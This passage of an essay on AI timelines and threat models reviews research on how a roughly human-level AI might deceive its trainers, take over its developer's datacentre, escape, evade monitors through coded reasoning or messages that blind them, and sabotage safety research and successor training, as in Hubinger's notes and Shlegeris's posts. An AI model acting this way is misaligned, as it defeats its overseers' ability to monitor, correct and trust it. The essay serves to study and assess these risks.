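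By August, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was November 2028, according to another reader's comment. That fits his July interview, published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), in which he put the full automation of AI research at the end of 2028. Lifland's dates are still years later, and in the discussion under *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he called it "somewhat concerning" that the gap between them had not closed. The AI Futures Project had published no newer timelines update by 2 October 2026.

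Other forecasters expect AGI later than Kokotajlo does. One of the same commenters reported that on 4 September 2026, the median date for AGI on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, was February 2033.

In January, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts for AGI were about four years apart. They define AGI in the same way and work from much the same evidence, but they disagree about what that evidence means. Their August forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Someone who expects governments to slow it down would forecast later dates.

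### Reasoning as if it were close

People can reason from the early dates without accepting them. In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, Cotra's colleague at Open Philanthropy, proposed "nearcasting", which means answering strategic questions about transformative AI on the assumption that it arrives soon, or at least in a world much like today's. The name comes from "nowcasts", which estimate who would win an election if people voted today.

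Karnofsky had several reasons for working this way. Today's companies facing a decision are easier to picture than unknown institutions in thirty years, and one can start with the familiar case and then ask how a later arrival would change the answer. If AI does come soon, people will have little time to think once that is obvious, so thinking in advance is most valuable in that case. He also hoped that repeating the exercise every few years would show which conclusions last. He conceded that people may be bad at reasoning about hypothetical futures, and expected any nearcast to look silly in some respects later.

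His scenario builds on a story that Cotra published in July 2022. Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, imagined a company called Magma that trains a single model, Alex, to do scientific research. She made three assumptions:

- Magma races forward. It trains the most powerful models it can and does not stop short of one that could defeat all of humanity.
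- Its training method keeps working. Magma gives Alex many kinds of task and rewards it according to human judgments and other measures of success. With a larger model and harder tasks, this is enough to produce an AI that advances science without help.
- Its safety effort is naive. Magma works hard to prevent everyday failures, such as prejudiced remarks or the deletion of somebody's code, but takes only the most obvious precautions against an AI takeover.

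Cotra thinks a takeover is more likely than not if all three assumptions hold. She adopted the first and third for the sake of argument, because she wanted to know what would happen without special precautions before discussing which ones might help.

In the first phase of the story, Alex stays in the lab. It runs on Magma's servers, cannot freely exchange information with the internet, and is easy to shut down or restore to an earlier version. It gradually learns that it is a model in training, and it learns how the people judging it think. Those people make mistakes, so Alex sometimes earns more reward by misleading them than by being honest. Training therefore pushes it to look safe at all times and to cheat when it can get away with it, which Cotra calls "playing the training game". The cheating can do only limited harm while Alex is in the lab.

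Magma then deploys many copies of Alex, which do research and development through the internet and fit decades of innovation into months. Magma still rewards them when things seem to be going well, but its staff understand less and less of what the copies are doing. Eventually Alex can get more of what it wants by permanently taking and defending control of its own rewards than by pleasing people. If it tries too early and Magma stops it, the obvious response is to punish the attempt in training. Cotra expects this to make Alex more patient, which would leave researchers with fewer warning signs.

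Every step of Cotra's scenario takes place in a recognisable company, with a training method that AI companies were already pursuing. Alex remains under control in the lab and takes over only after Magma has released a workforce far more capable than humanity's scientists. The scenario is therefore not yet about a roughly human-level AI escaping from the lab.

Karnofsky's *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (August 2022) asks what Magma, a hypothetical AI developer, could do to prevent the deployment of a dangerous AI. Magma has good reason to think it can build transformative AI within a year. It then has six months to two years to take special precautions before there is much chance that somebody else deploys such a system. If Magma acts too soon, it could release a dangerous AI, but if it waits too long, a less careful developer could deploy one first.

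One of Magma's tasks is to close off escape routes. Karnofsky wants the company to search constantly for security holes that an AI could use to hack its way out, and for ways it could manipulate staff. Other AI systems would help if possible. He thought unrestricted internet access might be enough for a sufficiently powerful AI to copy itself until its population rivalled humanity's.

Closing the holes that might let a finished model escape also improves training, because a model can exploit the same holes to cheat while it is being trained. Suppose an AI writes a program and secretly tampers with the development environment so that the program seems to work better than it does. If nobody notices, Magma rewards the tampering, and the model learns to look for more tricks of that kind.

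Magma's other tasks include judging the AI's work accurately, testing how it behaves in unfamiliar situations and gathering evidence about whether the precautions work. If the evidence suggests they don't, Magma should use it to argue for slowing AI development everywhere. Karnofsky also hoped that AI systems could check one another's reasoning and eventually take over much of the work of making later systems safe. That would help a company with so little time, but it would also give a misaligned AI a chance to sabotage that work.

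Two years may be too short even with that help. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that making superintelligence safe would probably take more than a year, because developers may have to stop and start again several times. He thought even a decade would probably not be enough if only humans did the research. Developers may also miss a failure, because an AI that knows it is misaligned can behave well until it no longer needs to. Karnofsky was more hopeful, calling the risk serious but not inevitable. He thought much depended on how cautious the main developers were and on whether AI's abilities grew in sudden jumps.

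### When early and gradual pull apart

Cotra warned that her story assumed shorter timelines and a sharper takeoff than she expected. She often pictured it happening in the late 2020s, although her revised forecast that year gave only a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030. In the story, science and the economy are moving at about their usual pace when Magma deploys Alex, and within a few years the world is unrecognisable. Cotra chose this version partly because it is easier to explain. She also thought transformative AI was more likely to arrive in roughly this way if it came sooner.

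Karnofsky added a similar caveat to his own scenario. If AI is about to transform the world and the world still looks much as it does today, the change must be fast. He thought this was one of the main ways reality was likely to differ from his nearcast. So the scenarios that best show what an early date adds assume a rapid takeoff, which neither writer thought was the most likely kind.

Cotra mainly expected slower development. She thought companies would train and improve large models continuously over many years, with more division of labour among different models. By the time transformative AI existed, the leading systems would have learned for years from the work of deployed predecessors. Most of those years would come before transformative AI, as systems became increasingly useful. Cotra did not say that AI would then stay at human level for many more years.

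Her main expectation also has no clear line between deploying today's model and training tomorrow's, so the lab is no longer the relatively safe place it was in the Alex story. If a company puts each model to work while it is still learning, an AI can have real access to the company's systems long before anyone builds something like the finished Alex. Companies that use AI agents to develop the next generation of agents look more like this than like Magma, which keeps its model in a sealed lab until a big release.

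An early date and a gradual takeoff therefore support different parts of the threat model. If advanced AI arrives soon, it is reasonable to assume that today's companies will build it with today's methods, so forecasters can describe the developer in detail. In a gradual takeoff, AI of moderate ability works inside those companies for a while, and people can study it before a stronger system replaces it. If AI arrives early but takeoff is fast, there may be only a few months of human-level AI to worry about. A gradual takeoff that starts later could still bring years of such AI, but it is much harder to predict what kind of organisation will run it.

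The 2023 essay *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out the case for wanting both. Its two writers did not work at OpenAI and did not fully accept the argument. They were reconstructing the view of the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had written that many there considered this combination the safest.

They granted that a slow takeoff with a long timeline would be better still, since it gives people just as much time during takeoff and more time before. But they argued that a slow takeoff is more likely if AI comes soon. In 2023 only a handful of companies were at the frontier. All were Western, and most said they took the risks seriously, so these companies might find it easier to agree to slow down than a larger and more varied group would later.

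The other part of the case is about "compute overhang", available computing power that developers have not yet used for their largest training runs. If developers wait while the world keeps making chips, a company that later uses them can suddenly train a far more capable system. Using the chips as they become available would bring AGI sooner but in smaller steps.

The essay then argues that a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it, because researchers can experiment on very powerful systems, governments can respond to AI that exists, and developers can use each model to help make the next one safe. Under these assumptions, it may be worth losing some time now to gain time later.

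In Davidson's simulation, earlier AGI goes with a faster takeoff, but this doesn't contradict the essay's claim about overhang. Davidson was comparing cases in which AGI is easier or harder to build, whereas the claim is about what happens if developers hurry while the difficulty stays the same. Someone who learns that AGI is coming soon should therefore expect a faster takeoff, but could still think that hurrying would slow the takeoff down.

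The first objection in the comments was that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology and companies mainly influence how soon it begins. Someone conceded this in a reply. The person who objected still favoured hurrying, based on numbers he made up. He supposed that hurrying would cut the chance of survival from 1% to 0% if takeoff is fast and safety is hard, but raise it from 5% to 50% if overhang matters a lot and safety is merely tricky. With both cases equally likely, the average chance is 25% with hurrying and 3% without. Nearly all of the difference comes from the 50% guess, for which he offered no evidence.

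Another commenter guessed that improvements in algorithms matter about as much as improvements in chips, so a six-month pause before takeoff might shorten takeoff by three months. On those figures, pausing is worthwhile unless a month during takeoff is more than twice as useful as a month before it. Someone else in the discussion thought it was ten times as useful for safety research, in which case the pause would gain six months and lose the equivalent of thirty. Both numbers are guesses, but the argument depends heavily on how useful the later time would be.

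That depends partly on whether people can still check the work. One objector did not see how anyone could reliably test an AI smarter than its testers. If he is right, the last part of takeoff would improve safety much less than the essay assumes, even if it lasts a long time. A gradual takeoff would still help while AI is roughly human-level, because people could understand much of what it does.

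The claim about overhang assumes that chip production will continue while developers wait. But chipmaking relies on a fragile supply chain that runs through several countries, and another commenter argued that factories would be easier to slow than software. If governments limited chip production during a pause, the overhang would not have to grow.

Easy coordination has become harder to rely on since 2023. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that the best Chinese models were about seven months behind the leading American ones on a combined index of benchmarks. If American companies agreed among themselves to slow takeoff by a year, they would lose that lead before the year was over, unless Chinese developers slowed down too.

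## Why would a roughly human-level AI start by escaping or sabotaging its lab?

Suppose that an AI about as able as a good engineer works at the company that built it, and that it badly wants something people would never let it have. Sooner or later it will have to get them out of its way. Many safety researchers expect such an AI to start with its developer's own computers, rather than with a weapon or an army. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

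1. A roughly human-level AI can't defeat humanity in a few brilliant acts.
2. Causing a catastrophe would therefore take it a great many actions, and its developer might notice any of them.
3. Removing the developer's ability to see or stop it would be far easier.
4. An AI that does research inside the company already has the access it needs for that.
5. If such an AI turns against people, they will therefore probably lose control of it inside the lab first.

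Much of this goes back to two short pieces by Buck Shlegeris, who says that many of the ideas came from other people.

### Stealing a datacentre is easier than inventing nanotechnology

In June 2022, Shlegeris described what he saw as the most typical catastrophic act by an AI, meaning one that is unacceptable even if it happens very rarely and the AI otherwise behaves well. The AI in his story is powerful and useful but can't yet make scientific progress without people. While working on software that the datacentre uses, it slips in a change that gives it control of every computer there, so it can alter what the staff see when they log in. They keep improving the AI for another month, unaware that some of what they see is fake. By then it can defend the datacentre openly and build factories. Shlegeris thought that if people were going to die, it would probably be at this point.

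He contrasted this with a story in which the AI works out how to build molecular machines, pays someone online to mix the right proteins, and ends up with nanobots. That AI needs a scientific breakthrough that no human has made, whereas the AI in the datacentre only needs to do something close to what skilled hackers already do. It also takes control of existing machines without creating anything of value.

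Shlegeris was imagining a situation so precarious that a few small changes could make people lose most of their control. The AI he had in mind wasn't capable of world-saving feats. If an AI could take over the world in one step, and its developer could reliably tell good steps from bad ones, the developer could ask for a few such feats and check each of them.

One reason to doubt that a human-level AI could find a single act that does enormous damage is that many clever people have had access to the same internet and laboratories, and none of them has caused a global catastrophe. This isn't conclusive, since very few people would want to. In his 2024 essay for Redwood Research, Shlegeris allowed that such acts might exist, but said that AI would have to be far better at causing catastrophes than at other work. He knew of no compelling argument for expecting this. The best he had heard was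 that an AI might need only a few actions to sabotage the training of its successor.

The premise that AI can't defeat people with a few brilliant acts depends on gradual takeoff, in which people build roughly human-level AI and put it to work before anyone builds superintelligence. If AI jumped straight from mediocre assistant to superintelligence, the first one to turn on people might well use nanobots. The premise doesn't depend on how soon human-level AI arrives.

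### Why fewer actions are safer for the AI

Some invented figures show why the number of actions matters. Suppose a plan for taking over the world needs 10,000 suspicious actions, and the developer's monitoring catches each one with a probability of one in a thousand. If the chances are independent of one another, then

*chance that nobody notices = 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00005*

or about one in 22,000. Now suppose the AI could switch off the monitoring with just 20 actions, each of which is fifty times as likely to be caught. Its chance of getting through all of them is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Every step is much riskier, but the plan as a whole is thousands of times more likely to work. Once nobody is watching, the AI can carry out the other 10,000 actions at leisure.

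This calculation is weak because it assumes that each suspicious action has an independent chance of being caught. A monitor that misses one may miss a thousand more for the same reason. Redwood Research lists several ways this could happen without any rogue deployment. An AI might find a message that makes the monitoring model permanently classify everything as safe, or reason in a code that neither people nor the monitor can read. It might also introduce errors that each look innocent but together do terrible harm, such as errors in intelligence reports that gradually lead a government into a foolish war.

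The premise about many actions depends on gradual takeoff, because the premise before it does, but it also depends on the developer monitoring how its model is used, which a company can choose not to do. If the developer sells its model with strict privacy guarantees, it may be unable to see someone trying one attack after another until something works.

### Escaping into the datacentre, or out of it

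The claim that escaping supervision is easier than causing a catastrophe does not depend on gradual takeoff or short timelines. As long as AI is software on ordinary computers, starting another copy takes little work, whether in 2028 or 2060. According to Redwood Research, ten chips for one hour could be enough for an AI to take thousands of unmonitored actions, which it could use to look for a way to run for longer.

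Shlegeris considers a rogue copy inside the company harder to prevent than a theft of the weights, but easier to shut down. An AI that stays inside has some of the best chips in the world and a chance to influence the next model, but somebody could cut the power. If it escapes, it is much safer from its developer but has to find its own computers.

In one later online discussion, a participant tried to work out what a copy inside the lab and a copy outside it would each do next. The copy inside could interfere with the next training run, or take chips meant for experiments to train a bigger model than the company had planned. It might also try to use its position to escape fully. The copy outside could earn money from work that AI companies refuse to do, including crime, and could undercut their prices because it has no training costs to recover. It would probably still be much poorer than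 the leading companies. But if it might build a far stronger AI within a year, its developer might have to race against it while relying on other copies of the same misaligned model for most of the work.

A reader of the 2022 post thought it considered too few possibilities. An AI might also break into a computer somewhere else, talk a stranger into buying computing power for it, persuade a researcher that it deserves more, or threaten someone who can provide it. Shlegeris accepted nearly all of these and said they fit his point, because in each case the AI takes over resources that let it act where people can't see or interfere. He later wished he had named both escape and control of the datacentre as typical, and a year after the post he thought they were about equally likely.

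The same reader doubted that the AI had to take anything by force, because it might trade for computing power. Shlegeris replied that this depends on whose money the AI spends. If it rents servers with funds its developer gave it, it is still diverting the developer's resources. An AI that instead sold its own invention for trillions of dollars would have created something new, but he expected AI to be able to divert resources before it could do that.

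The reader's other worry is that a reckless company might give its AI nearly full control of the datacentre and of its own training, with almost no safeguards, and carry on until the AI kills everyone. The AI doesn't escape in that scenario because it was never confined. The five-step argument is about a company that takes at least some precautions. We can infer little from it about a company that takes none, except that its AI could skip a step.

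### Who gives the AI its access?

Shlegeris thought that whether rogue internal deployment is a problem depends on how the AI does its work. He thought the problem was probably serious if AI research agents do a lot of research with direct access to the file of model weights. A company can instead let the agents send questions to a model and receive answers, in which case they never handle the file.

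This premise depends on short timelines because it is based on how companies work today. A company with thirty years to prepare might design its systems so that no single worker, human or AI, can start an unmonitored copy. Gradual takeoff also matters because it makes AI useful as a researcher before it is powerful enough to do without the company.

Human employees have access similar to the AI's. A spy, or an executive who wants the model's help in a power struggle, could run it without its safeguards, which is called a rogue deployment. Hackers who break in but can't get the weights out could run a copy inside the datacentre and use it remotely. Redwood Research therefore suggests that precautions against disloyal staff and outside attackers might mostly be enough against human-level AI. That overlap would help if managers take spies more seriously than plotting software. But Redwood's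 Buck Shlegeris also thinks safety researchers shouldn't leave rogue deployments to the security department, because starting one is quite likely to be the best strategy for the company's own coding agents if they are plotting.

### How many copies could there be?

Even after escaping supervision, an AI no cleverer than an engineer would still have to defeat everyone else. It could make up for its limited ability by running many copies of itself. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), published on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky estimated how many copies of an AI a company could run with the computing power it had used to train that AI.

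He supposed that training a human-level AI takes 10³⁰ FLOP and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Dividing one by the other gives

*10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 317 million years*

of work by a single copy. That is enough for about 300 million copies to work for a year each. Karnofsky put this at more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. Whether they can all work at once depends on how long training took. If it took a year, the same chips can run about 317 million copies side by side. If it took three months, the chips must be four times as fast in total, and can run well over a billion.

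The estimate is rough. Karnofsky based it on Cotra's biological anchors report, but he assumed that running the AI would take a tenth as much computation as her central figure. With her figure and the same training run, the estimate falls to about 32 million. It would rise if training took more computation, which is largely why Davidson's estimate was in the trillions. For comparison, Anthropic had 30,000 research agents in August 2026, about a ten-thousandth of Karnofsky's estimate.

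Karnofsky thought a population of roughly human-level AI copies could defeat humanity even if none of them were superintelligent. The copies could earn money, rent more hardware and research how to run still more copies. They could recruit people with bribes, threats or sincere promises of good treatment later. If they had somewhere safe from shutdown, they could also develop weapons.

While the company is watching, though, extra copies also give it more actions to check and more chances to catch one that exposes the others. Extra copies help a rogue AI most when nobody is monitoring them. This is another reason for it to want control of the datacentre, which already has enough chips to run an enormous workforce of copies. A stolen copy on one rented server would have to start almost from nothing.

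Keeping the number of AIs small might not remove the danger. On Cold Takes, Karnofsky cites the researcher Carl Shulman's image of "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". If cautious governments allowed human-level AI to run on only a tiny share of the world's computers, an escaped copy could still try to use the rest. Escape would then be more dangerous than control of the datacentre. The copy could break into a few servers, find some human helpers and rent more machines through them, and outsiders might mistake the operation for an ordinary trading firm.

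### The exception is sabotage

A human-level AI might also cause a catastrophe by leaving most of the work, including the difficult part, to its successor. If it helps train the next model, it may be able to pass on its own aims. The company then tests the successor, concludes that it is safe and gives it more freedom. The successor doesn't need to escape, because the company has allowed every copy of it to run.

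Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, describes such a case in *Catastrophic sabotage as a major threat model for human-level AI systems* (2024), a collection of rough personal notes. He borrows Cotra's imaginary company, Magma, whose model runs experiments on its own, including some that test whether the model itself is misaligned. The model is misaligned and wants its successors to share its goal. People approve each of its actions but don't suspect it.

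The model mislabels evidence of its own deception whenever it finds any. It designs tests so that it will recognise them when it takes them, and it adds bugs that make safety methods look more successful than they are. Magma finds some of the bugs but attributes them to ordinary carelessness. The model also writes code that looks alarming but is harmless, so that reviewers get used to false alarms.

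Hubinger thinks a model needs four abilities to escape or sabotage its lab. It has to understand its situation, including when an experiment is about itself. It has to make a good plan. Its many copies have to follow that plan consistently, either by finding a way to communicate or by working out what the others will do. And it has to judge which actions would arouse suspicion, and pass up many opportunities to act.

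There seem to be two kinds of sabotage. Poisoning one set of training data might take very few steps, which would make it a true exception to the claim that catastrophes need many. The long deception of Magma's researchers takes a great many steps, any of which could go wrong, but nobody can easily tell this kind of sabotage from a mistake. A company usually just fixes a bug it finds in an experiment, whereas it would know it had a serious problem if it caught an AI copying its own weights.

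Some of Hubinger's readers found Magma implausibly trusting. They thought a sensible company would have a different model check the work, or plant faulty examples to see whether the AI reports them, since the AI might not be able to tell these from its own work. One reader thought a company was more likely to catch an early attempt and become more careful than to meet a model that succeeds the first time. These are good precautions, and they support Hubinger's concern, since he wanted companies to take them.

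Hubinger proposes a war game to test whether a model could succeed. A misaligned model faces the company's full set of safety tests, which would expose it by default. One copy writes a strategy, and the others must carry it out without communicating unless they can secretly open a channel. The model wins if it gets itself released, steals its own weights or ensures that a similar model is released later. Human teams would play too, and the difficulty is about right if most unprepared teams fail and some well-prepared ones win. Hubinger doesn't expect anyone to be able to build this test soon.

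Companies already use this way of thinking to assess their models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists nine routes by which Anthropic thought its models might contribute to a catastrophe. Two are rogue deployments, one outside the company and one inside. Four concern later models or the research that is supposed to make them safe:

- doing poor work across safety research in general
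- sabotaging particular safety projects
- leaving backdoors in code for future misaligned models to use
- poisoning those models' training data

The other three routes are leaks that harm the company, sabotage of research at other AI developers, and sabotage of decisions in major governments. Sabotage takes up more of Anthropic's list than escape does, though the number of routes doesn't measure how likely each one is.

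Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4, its leading model in mid-2025, was very low. The model often failed at tasks that took more than tens of minutes, it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning during complex work, and it probably had no dangerous goals that lasted across conversations. METR agreed that the risk was low, but thought the model might do some misaligned reasoning without writing it down, and that a misaligned model might benefit from pretending to be weaker than it is.

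Anthropic's first two reasons are about what the model couldn't do, so they weaken as models improve. By early 2026, METR had concluded that agents inside the leading companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments.

### Wouldn't it rather make a deal?

All of this assumes that the AI would rather take what it wants than bargain for it. Matthew Barnett, who co-founded an AI start-up, thinks bargaining is more likely. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he doubts that any single AI will ever be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. He expects misaligned AIs to campaign for legal rights instead, and then to take jobs and acquire property. This might leave people better off, since trade can benefit both sides. He compares these AIs to genetically engineered humans, who might become much smarter than everyone else but would probably still work within existing institutions.

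The case for starting with escape or sabotage instead of open revolt is particularly strong for an AI only slightly beyond human ability. Without good robots, it needs people to keep the power stations running. If it revolts and fails, people can switch it off. Other AIs might also report it in return for a reward.

Gradual progress supports both this objection and the fear of escape. Barnett expects a diffuse transition, with many competing agents and none that wins everything. People can therefore share most of Christiano's forecast and still disagree about whether an AI engineer would be a threat.

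But AIs currently have little to bargain with. They can't own property, and a developer that dislikes a model's aims can retrain or replace it. The AIs Barnett describes would have to behave well for years before they could expect anything in return, and most models don't stay in use that long. Even with legal rights, an AI might not earn much if any company could train another to do the same job for less.

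The objection also applies more strongly to an AI starting a war than to one hiding a spare copy of itself. A copy that the company can't retrain might even improve the AI's bargaining position. Subtle sabotage carries little risk for the AI if the company is likely to mistake it for an error. In a discussion of the philosopher Leonard Dung's paper *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, one defender of the argument says that a powerful AI that acts as a single agent and cares nothing for people would plausibly try to take control. He finds the outcome hard to predict if the AI's copies don't cooperate, or if it cares about people a little.

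### A week, a year or ten years

If the human-level period lasts only a week, most of the argument no longer matters. *The Problem*, an essay on the danger of superintelligence, uses the board game Go to show how quickly AI can pass through the human range. Within a year, AI went from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. A later program, AlphaGo Zero, learned the game from scratch and far surpassed every human player in three days. Go is a single game with clear rules, so this is weak evidence about research or engineering. But if AI passed through the human range that fast in those fields too, there would be no time for the month of faked screens in Shlegeris's story, and hardly any for the company to hand its research over to AI. A human-level AI could still spoil its successor's training if that took only a few actions. Otherwise,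 the concern would be the superintelligence that arrived the following week, which might not need many actions to do damage.

The argument works much better over a year. AIs could be doing most of the company's research, and it would be too late to redesign the datacentre around them. The company might train several new models in that time, and each model could try to influence the next. Control of the datacentre would also be worth more than escape, because a stolen copy would soon be out of date, while a copy inside could benefit from every improvement its developer made. An AI would have little reason to wait for legal rights if it expected the company to replace it in two months.

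If the period lasts ten years, human-level AIs have far more time to do harm, but so much time also helps people prevent it. An escaped copy could spend years making money and finding allies. But companies could catch early attempts, learn from them and rebuild their security. Governments could decide whether AIs may own property, which would make Barnett's bargain more realistic. One commenter on *The Problem* argued that even several years of human-level AI would complicate the argument that AI would eventually take over, because the first wildly superhuman systems would arrive in a very different world.

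The lab would also become a less obvious place for trouble to begin. After ten years, human-level AIs would probably be running businesses, driving lorries and perhaps flying military drones, as in Karnofsky's scenario of a large AI population that behaves well until it sees an opportunity. Their owners might already have put some of them in charge of datacentres, so those AIs would not need to steal one.

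## Did the forecasts cause the change in attention?

Gradual progress and short timelines fit the fear of lab escape well, but that doesn't show that forecasts caused it. A forecast can be a premise of a fear, meaning that the fear makes little sense if the forecast is wrong. It can be what first made people think of the danger. Or people who were already worried can use it later as a justification. Suppose a town votes for a flood wall because the mayor's cellar flooded, and a year later an engineer forecasts heavier rain. The forecast played no part in the vote, even though the mayor will now cite it and the case for the wall may depend on it.

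The lab-escape threat model assumes a gradual takeoff, in which AI becomes useful inside a lab before it becomes overwhelmingly powerful. To find out whether forecasts also prompted the change in attention, one needs to know what people wrote, when they wrote it, and what they say about their reasons.

### Which came first?

In June 2022, Shlegeris published *The prototypical catastrophic AI action is getting root access to its datacenter*, a post about an AI that secretly takes over the machines it runs on. Davidson released the draft of his takeoff report on 23 January 2023, together with *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. Shlegeris therefore can't have got the idea for his post by reading Davidson's report.

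Davidson's argument was older than the report, though. Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, accused Open Philanthropy, the foundation that employed Davidson, of promoting timelines that were far too long, and asked for evidence to the contrary. In the LessWrong discussion of that post, someone who had helped engineer Davidson's model recalled that Davidson had the basic argument in a spreadsheet by December 2021 and spent the next year adding features and answering feedback. People who talked to him could therefore have known his main conclusions six months before Shlegeris published.

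That leaves room for influence, but the datacentre post shows no sign of it. Shlegeris cites no forecast, and he borrows from Christiano only a way of dividing safety problems by whether a single bad action could be a disaster. His story needs a period in which AI is useful but still depends on people. A few months would be enough, so the story gives no reason to think he expected that period to last many years.

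| Date | Forecasts | Escape and sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Christiano argues for a gradual takeoff | |
| 2020 | Cotra estimates when training compute will suffice for transformative AI | |
| December 2021 | Davidson has his takeoff model in a spreadsheet | |
| June 2022 | | Shlegeris describes an AI taking over its datacentre |
| Summer 2022 | Cotra moves her median to about 2040 | Cotra publishes the story of Alex, and Karnofsky asks how its developer could prevent escape |
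| 2023 | Davidson releases a draft in January and the final report in June | |
| 2024 | | Shlegeris defines rogue deployments, and Hubinger writes about sabotage |
| 2025 | Kokotajlo, Lifland and others publish *AI 2027* | Anthropic assesses the risk of sabotage by its own models |

Christiano's essay is more likely than Davidson's report to have prompted the change in attention, since it came out four years before the datacentre post and many of the same people read both. But four years is a long delay, which suggests that something else was also needed.

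Forecasts of short timelines predate 2022. In a reply to Yudkowsky, the philosopher Toby Ord described an exercise he ran in 2017 at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre. He and seven others each drew a curve of how likely AGI was by each date, without seeing the others' curves. Their medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079, with a group median of 2034. William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, remembered a "Great AI Timelines Scare" that year. He recalled that a couple of leading safety researchers had argued that AGI might be five years away, and that the success of the Go programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero had frightened people.

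A commenter on LessWrong recalled a confidential talk in 2018 by people close to Open Philanthropy who took short timelines seriously but didn't want to say so in public. They feared that others would hear that AI was important without hearing that it was dangerous. If such secrecy was common, the dates of published forecasts are a poor record of when people changed their minds.

*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports a median AGI date of 2033 among 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk in 2026. The group behind Ord's figure, surveyed nine years earlier, expected AGI at nearly the same date, but the time remaining had fallen from 17 years to seven. The two groups contained different people and probably meant different things by AGI, and some forecasters, such as Kokotajlo, did move their dates by decades. Still, timelines may have become shorter for some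 researchers mainly because time passed.

### How many people were involved?

Very few people seem to have been behind both the forecasts and the stories of AI takeover, judging by whom the writers credit. Shlegeris writes that he thinks the researcher Carl Shulman came up with the central example in the datacentre post, in which the AI tampers with the program that staff use to log in. In his acknowledgements, Davidson thanks Shulman "especially for introducing many of the core ideas". Shulman may therefore have contributed to both the best-known story about an AI taking over its lab and the best-known calculation of how long takeoff will last.

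Cotra was also thanked for commenting on the datacentre post, along with Ryan Greenblatt and Jenny Nitishinskaya. A year later, Davidson thanked 27 people for feedback on his report, including Cotra, Christiano, Karnofsky, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Yudkowsky. The report also drew on Cotra's forecast. Kokotajlo had written most of a section of *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, the post that came with the draft. Staff at Epoch AI had programmed the model, as Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* confirms. Karnofsky put Cotra's story about Alex on his own blog and built his nearcast on it.

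Acknowledgements show who read a draft, but they are weak evidence of who persuaded whom. Davidson's acknowledgements include Yudkowsky, who thinks forecasts of this kind are worthless. But the few people involved had been talking to one another for years, so the forecasts and the threat model could easily have come from the same conversations. In that case, neither simply caused the other, and their agreement would not provide two independent reasons for concern.

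The best circumstantial evidence that forecasts prompted the change is how unusual this group's expectations were. According to another participant in the LessWrong discussion, Cotra's 2020 report predicted that somebody would spend $1 billion on a training run in 2025. In 2022 a panel of superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, expected the largest run of 2024 to cost $35 million and the largest run of 2050 to cost $300 million. Someone who believed Cotra, unlike someone who believed the superforecasters, had good reason in 2020 to picture a company with an enormous datacentre and a very capable model inside it. But most of the people who believed Cotra had already been worried about AI for years, so they might have pictured the same thing without her numbers.

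### What else could have drawn attention to the lab?

Attention may instead have changed because language models gave researchers something to study. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024, after ChatGPT had made such models famous. Seven expected the first human-level AI to be broadly like the language models of the time, and four expected something quite different. Two of the seven thought researchers should concentrate on language models regardless of how likely they were to lead to human-level AI, because nobody can study a system that doesn't exist yet. The write-up compares this to watching out for a lorry coming straight at you, even though heart disease is more likely to kill you.

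That is a reason to study today's models even if AGI is forty years away. The danger, as Daniel Filan pointed out in his interview, is that AGI may not resemble them. Not long before, many people had expected general intelligence to look like AlphaGo because it was the exciting system of the day.

Language models explain the spread of the idea better than its origin. ChatGPT came out about six months after the datacentre post. Shlegeris could have had GPT-3 in mind, but his story would work with any software that can write code. After ChatGPT, it became much easier to imagine an AI colleague with a login and a task list, and easier to explain to an outsider what it might do wrong.

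Researchers could also run experiments on these models, which they couldn't do with an imaginary superintelligence. The appeal of these experiments was partly tied to the forecasts, because experiments on weak models are most informative about strong ones if ability grows gradually and the same problems appear first in a mild form. The results are less useful if you expect a sudden jump, because the dangerous system may work differently from all the earlier ones.

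The forecasts did not include a long period of human-level AI, however. Four of the 17 experts interviewed thought that a "hard takeoff" was likely, meaning that AI would become superintelligent within months or less once it could do AI research. One thought it unlikely, and most gave no clear answer. Cotra expected the transition to take between several months and a couple of years. David Krueger, an academic researcher, found it highly plausible that the world could go from roughly normal to overrun by superhuman AI in less than a month. None of the 17 came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky's views are most common, and including MIRI would presumably have added more people who expect a fast takeoff.

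The AI companies' own plans are another possible cause, since it is natural to worry about AI systems that do research inside a lab if the lab says it is going to build them. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) report in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said that automating scientific discovery is one of the company's main priorities. They interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025, and 20 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

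Many interviewees also expected companies to keep such systems to themselves. The paper gives this as 17 of 25 in one place and as half of the 20 who answered clearly in another, so the share depends on how one counts the qualified answers. They reasoned that selling a model that speeds up AI research would help competitors, and that chips that serve customers can't run experiments. One participant guessed that $100,000 of computing power might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. Others thought companies would have to sell their best models anyway to show investors growing revenue.

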